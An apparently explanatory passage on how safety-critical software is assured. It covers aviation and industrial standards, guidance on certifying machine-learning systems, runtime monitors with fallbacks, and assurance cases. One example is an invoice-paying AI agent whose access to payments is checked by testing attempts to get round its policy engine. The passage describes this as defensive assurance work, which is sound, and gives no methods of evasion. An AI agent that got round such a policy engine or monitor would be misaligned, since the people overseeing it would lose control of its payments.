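Keystone had only recently begun when Donaldson described it in November 2026. If it succeeds, users will know that the software computes the model's outputs faithfully. The proof won't establish that those outputs are good, since a proved system would reproduce a model's bad legal advice exactly.

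### How safety standards combine proof, test and process

Industries that have long depended on safety-critical software usually combine more than one kind of evidence. Airliner software normally follows DO-178C, a 2011 standard that assigns each program a level from A to E according to the worst effect of a failure. Level A is for software whose failure could cause a catastrophe, and Level E is for software with no effect on safety. A Level A program must satisfy 71 objectives, compared with 26 for Level D. The objectives include linking every piece of code to a requirement, independent review of the work, and thorough testing.

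For Level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For the A320's rule that both struts must be compressed, three tests are enough: both compressed, only the left, and only the right. These tests can reveal that a programmer wrote "or" instead of "and". They would not have revealed the problem at Warsaw, where the code did what the rule required.

DO-178C sets no failure probability for software, because nobody can test a program for a billion hours. It relies on the idea that a careful process produces reliable programs. Airliners' safety record supports this, but nobody has measured how much each of the standard's objectives contributes to reliability.

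The DO-333 supplement lets developers use formal proof instead of some tests and reviews. They must justify that their method never reports a false property as true, and must still test the program on the actual computer. Airbus had already replaced some tests of individual routines with proofs for the A380.

IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems, sets numerical targets for four safety integrity levels. A protection system that rarely has to act must fail on fewer than one in 100 demands at level 2, and fewer than one in 10,000 at level 4. If the pressure in a boiler becomes dangerous once in ten years, a level 2 shut-off system should allow an explosion less than once in 1,000 years.

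Engineers calculate these figures for hardware from the failure rates of its parts. They allow for shared causes of failure with a "beta factor", the fraction of failures that affect all the duplicate parts at once. The tenth in the two-layer example above is a beta factor of 10%. For software, the standard again recommends development methods, and it recommends formal methods most strongly at level 4.

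### Machine learning in aircraft

A neural network fits badly into this system. Developers can link a line of ordinary code to a requirement, but they can't do the same for an individual parameter. Requirements for test coverage also become much less useful, because the same few lines of code do the arithmetic for the whole network. A handful of tests can run every line and reveal almost nothing about what the network has learned.

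In guidance from 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore asks for evidence about the learning itself. Developers must define the conditions in which the system will operate, and show that the training and test data represent those conditions and that the system performs well on data it has not seen. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, and that stop learning before they enter service. In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI for consultation.

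The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap similarly distinguishes systems that have finished learning from systems that continue to learn in use. It favours starting with applications where failures matter less and extending the methods as experience grows.

Runtime assurance is a way to use learned systems sooner. Sha describes an aircraft in which complex guidance software, certified only to Level C, gives commands to a Level A autopilot. Engineers could similarly pair a neural network with a conventional monitor and fallback that meet Level A, and could then accept weaker evidence about the network. ASTM International's standard F3269 covers aircraft that use this design. As with the car, the design works only if a simple controller can always take over safely.

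### Assurance cases

Somebody has to judge whether all this evidence is enough. An assurance case is a written argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It divides the main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For the agent that pays invoices, part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The policy engine permits only what the rules allow | Proof about the model, and tests comparing the engine with it |
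| The rules express what the company wants | Review by the finance department, and a trial on last year's payments |
| The agent cannot pay without the engine | Inspection of its access rights, and attempts to get round them |
| Fewer than one permitted payment in 1,000 is a mistake | An audit of about 3,000 randomly chosen payments that finds none |

Only the first claim is proved, and the last can only be measured. Listing the four claims together makes it harder to present the proof as evidence for the other three. It also shows what to recheck after a change. If the company updates the AI model, it needs a new audit, but the proof about the policy engine is still valid.

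An assurance case can also give false confidence, because the people who write it usually want the system approved. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, probably after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because the type had flown for decades. Reviewers of an assurance case therefore need to look for evidence against each claim, as ARIA's independent team does when it tries to break software that its builders have proved correct.
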